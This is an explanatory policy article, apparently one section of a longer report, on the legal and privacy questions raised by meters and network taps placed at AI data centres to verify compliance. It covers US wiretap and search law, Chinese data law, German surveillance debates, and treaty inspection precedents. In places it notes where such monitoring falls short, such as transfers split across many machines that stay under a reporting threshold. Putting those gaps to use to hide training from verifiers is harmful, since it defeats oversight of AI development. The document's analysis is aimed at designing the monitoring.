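American law separates content from addresses more sharply than European law does. The Wiretap Act tightly restricts the interception of content. For addresses and routing data, officials can get a court order under the Pen Register Act by certifying that the information is relevant to a criminal investigation. Companies may record such data to run their own networks. But neither law provides for permanent sensors for checking an industry's compliance with rules, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law. Collecting traffic totals, which contain no addresses, would be much less of a legal problem.

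US law may restrict the collection of power readings. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a federal appeals court held that a city was conducting a search under the US Constitution when it recorded households' electricity use every 15 minutes. The court allowed the readings because the city needed them to run its grid and was not looking for crimes. A data centre has a weaker claim to privacy than a home, but the meters in Kimpson and colleagues' study must take at least two readings a second, 1,800 times as many as in Naperville, and would be used to find violations.

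In the United States, inspectors usually need consent or a warrant to enter the non-public areas of a business. The Supreme Court has made exceptions for closely regulated industries such as mining and gun dealing, and Congress could try to regulate AI data centres as closely.

The 1998 law that implements the chemical weapons treaty in the United States is a useful precedent. If a site's owner refuses entry, the government must get a warrant, even though the treaty promises access. The president may also refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, and inspectors may not send samples to laboratories abroad. Similar conditions in an AI treaty would let the United States block an inspection of its most sensitive data centre and keep the underlying data in the country.

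China's government could easily install nodes, because Chinese law requires network operators to assist the security agencies and to keep network logs for at least six months, but foreigners would have trouble reading the data. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. Companies also need a security assessment before they export data that the state classes as important, which could well include detailed readings from the largest AI sites.

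Rival governments might therefore accept a design in which the raw data never leaves the host country. The proposed facility for re-running declared work could be located there too. The verifier would still need the right to keep the hashes and some assurance that the host could not change the rules during an investigation.

### Could the network become a surveillance system?

Civil-liberties groups would have good reason to worry that a government could use AI monitoring nodes to watch its citizens. The German case shows how the permitted uses of a tap can expand without any change to the cables. Reporter ohne Grenzen says the six-month storage of content is a new power. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte warned that the July draft would let the BND pass unfiltered traffic, including purely domestic messages, to foreign services and the German army.

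Supporters of monitoring can reply that the nodes don't have to collect anything private, because they could record only counts, hashes or power. This argument is most convincing for power meters. A site's power curve contains no messages or addresses, and intercepting those would require installing different equipment, not just changing the law or the software.

The reply is weaker for hashes. The tap still reads the content, and the operator has to store it. To check samples, the verification facility might also have to re-run millions of conversations a year. No human needs to read these conversations, and the facility could delete them afterwards. But the stored traffic would be an enormous archive of private exchanges with an AI, and a government could later demand access to it for other reasons, so the law would have to forbid that explicitly.

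Hashes of traffic at an exchange would be useless because the verifier would have nothing to compare them with. The traffic belongs to hundreds of networks and their customers, who have no duty to store it.

Traffic counts at an exchange are harmless but nearly useless for finding a training run. The verifier would need packet samples with addresses, which also reveal what ordinary people do. A household that watches an hour of high-definition video at 5 Mbps receives about 1.5 million packets. An exchange that samples one packet in 10,000 would record about 150 of them, enough to show which household used which service and when.

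Replacing the addresses with pseudonyms only partly solves this, because each machine has to keep the same pseudonym. In its comments on the July draft, Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte sees a considerable risk that people could be identified from obscured data if it is used to trace who communicates with whom. An AI monitoring node would use its samples for much the same purpose.

A better safeguard would be to process the samples inside the exchange and report only very large transfers. For example, the node could report two addresses only if they exchanged data at an average of more than 0.5 Gbps over a whole day. The text download in the earlier example, at 0.8 Gbps, would exceed that if it ran between two machines. A household would have to transfer more than 5.4 terabytes in a day to appear in the reports. The node would miss a download shared among many machines, so lawmakers would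 be giving up some detection for privacy. It would still briefly read everyone's addresses, and the public would have to trust that nobody had reprogrammed it to keep more.

The reply therefore fails for exchange nodes once they become useful, unless the equipment itself limits what they can report. Exchange nodes also add less than taps and meters do at known sites, which makes the intrusion harder to justify. A court would ask whether satellite images, utility records and chip registries could find the same sites without accessing anyone's communications.

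### Licences, contracts and treaties

A government can place nodes by at least four legal routes, and none of them binds everyone whose cooperation the network needs.

| Route | Who is bound | Who is not |
|---|---|---|
| National licensing | Companies that run AI data centres in the country | Sites abroad, and probably the country's own military |
| Export-licence conditions | Foreign buyers of controlled chips | Sites with older, smuggled or locally made chips, and sites in the exporting country |
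| Voluntary agreement | Companies or governments that sign, for as long as they stay | Everyone else |
| Treaty with inspection rights | States that ratify it, and their companies once national law applies it | States that stay out or withdraw |

National licensing would give the clearest right of access. A government could require meters and taps as a condition of running more than a certain number of chips, much as other industries have to accept safety inspectors. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report large training runs but doesn't require sensors. A licence alone would not reassure a rival government, because the licensing government would be checking companies that it may want to protect. The licensing government would also need a separate legal basis for any tap that accesses customers' data.

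The US can use export conditions to regulate data centres in other countries without a treaty. It already requires some foreign data centres to obtain a licence because of who rents their chips, and it could require the same sites to accept a power meter. The host country's law would still apply, so a data centre in Frankfurt could break German law if it copied its customers' traffic to comply with an American licence. Host governments may also object to devices that send data to the US government, particularly because American sites would not be required to have them.

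Companies could agree to nodes voluntarily much sooner, and a contract can settle who owns the readings and who sees them. Firms with something to gain are most likely to sign, such as a cloud provider that wants to show customers or regulators what its chips are doing. A company planning a secret run has no reason to join. Voluntary schemes are therefore better for testing equipment than for catching violators, and the test results could help lawmakers decide what to require later.

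Only a treaty could give one government the right to check another's sites. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) looked for precedents among 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with more members, an international institution supplied the inspectors in 47% of cases, because hundreds of inspections between pairs of states would be hard to coordinate. Institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often.

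A first agreement between only the United States and China would probably follow the two-party pattern, in which each country inspects the other. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, about 30 American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and checked every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither side had to let the other's inspectors study its production line. A tap on a data centre's outside connections would similarly monitor the exits.

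For a treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation. It would first combine power-grid data, chip export records, cloud data and readings that companies volunteer, then use on-site inspections to follow up anything unusual. The treaty would also forbid interference with satellites and other national intelligence sources. All ten such clauses in the researchers' sample come from treaties between two states, so including one in a treaty with many members would be new.

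Their boldest suggestion is that an unusual reading should trigger an inspection automatically. Under existing treaties, one government usually has to accuse another first, and few want to accuse the ally of a great power. Automatic inspections would remove the need for an accusation but would send inspectors to innocent sites. In the earlier example with 1,000 sites, there would be about 365 needless inspections a year if only the power meters could trigger them, and about 4,000 if the taps could too. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out around 3,000 verification activities a year, so only the smaller number looks manageable for an organisation of that size.

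Staffing could also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI changes within 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons treaty's procedures have stayed largely the same since 1997. An AI treaty would need a way to update its technical rules without asking every parliament to ratify them again.

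### Where diplomacy stands

Diplomats are still discussing principles, and no government has formally proposed a treaty that would put sensors in other countries' data centres. The most recent initiative is the Manchester Compact, which Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, announced on 30 November 2026. Britain will seek agreement on it during its 2027 G20 presidency, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

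Independent checks are the part of the compact closest to a monitoring network, but they could range from testing finished models to inspecting data centres. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but its declarations don't legally bind members. Even a successful compact would therefore not give inspectors the right to enter a building or anyone permission to tap a cable.

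The international monitoring body that Finland and Norway are promoting would suit this purpose better. If its supporters went ahead without the United States, they could place nodes on their own territory and agree how to share the readings, but most of the world's largest AI data centres would remain outside their reach.
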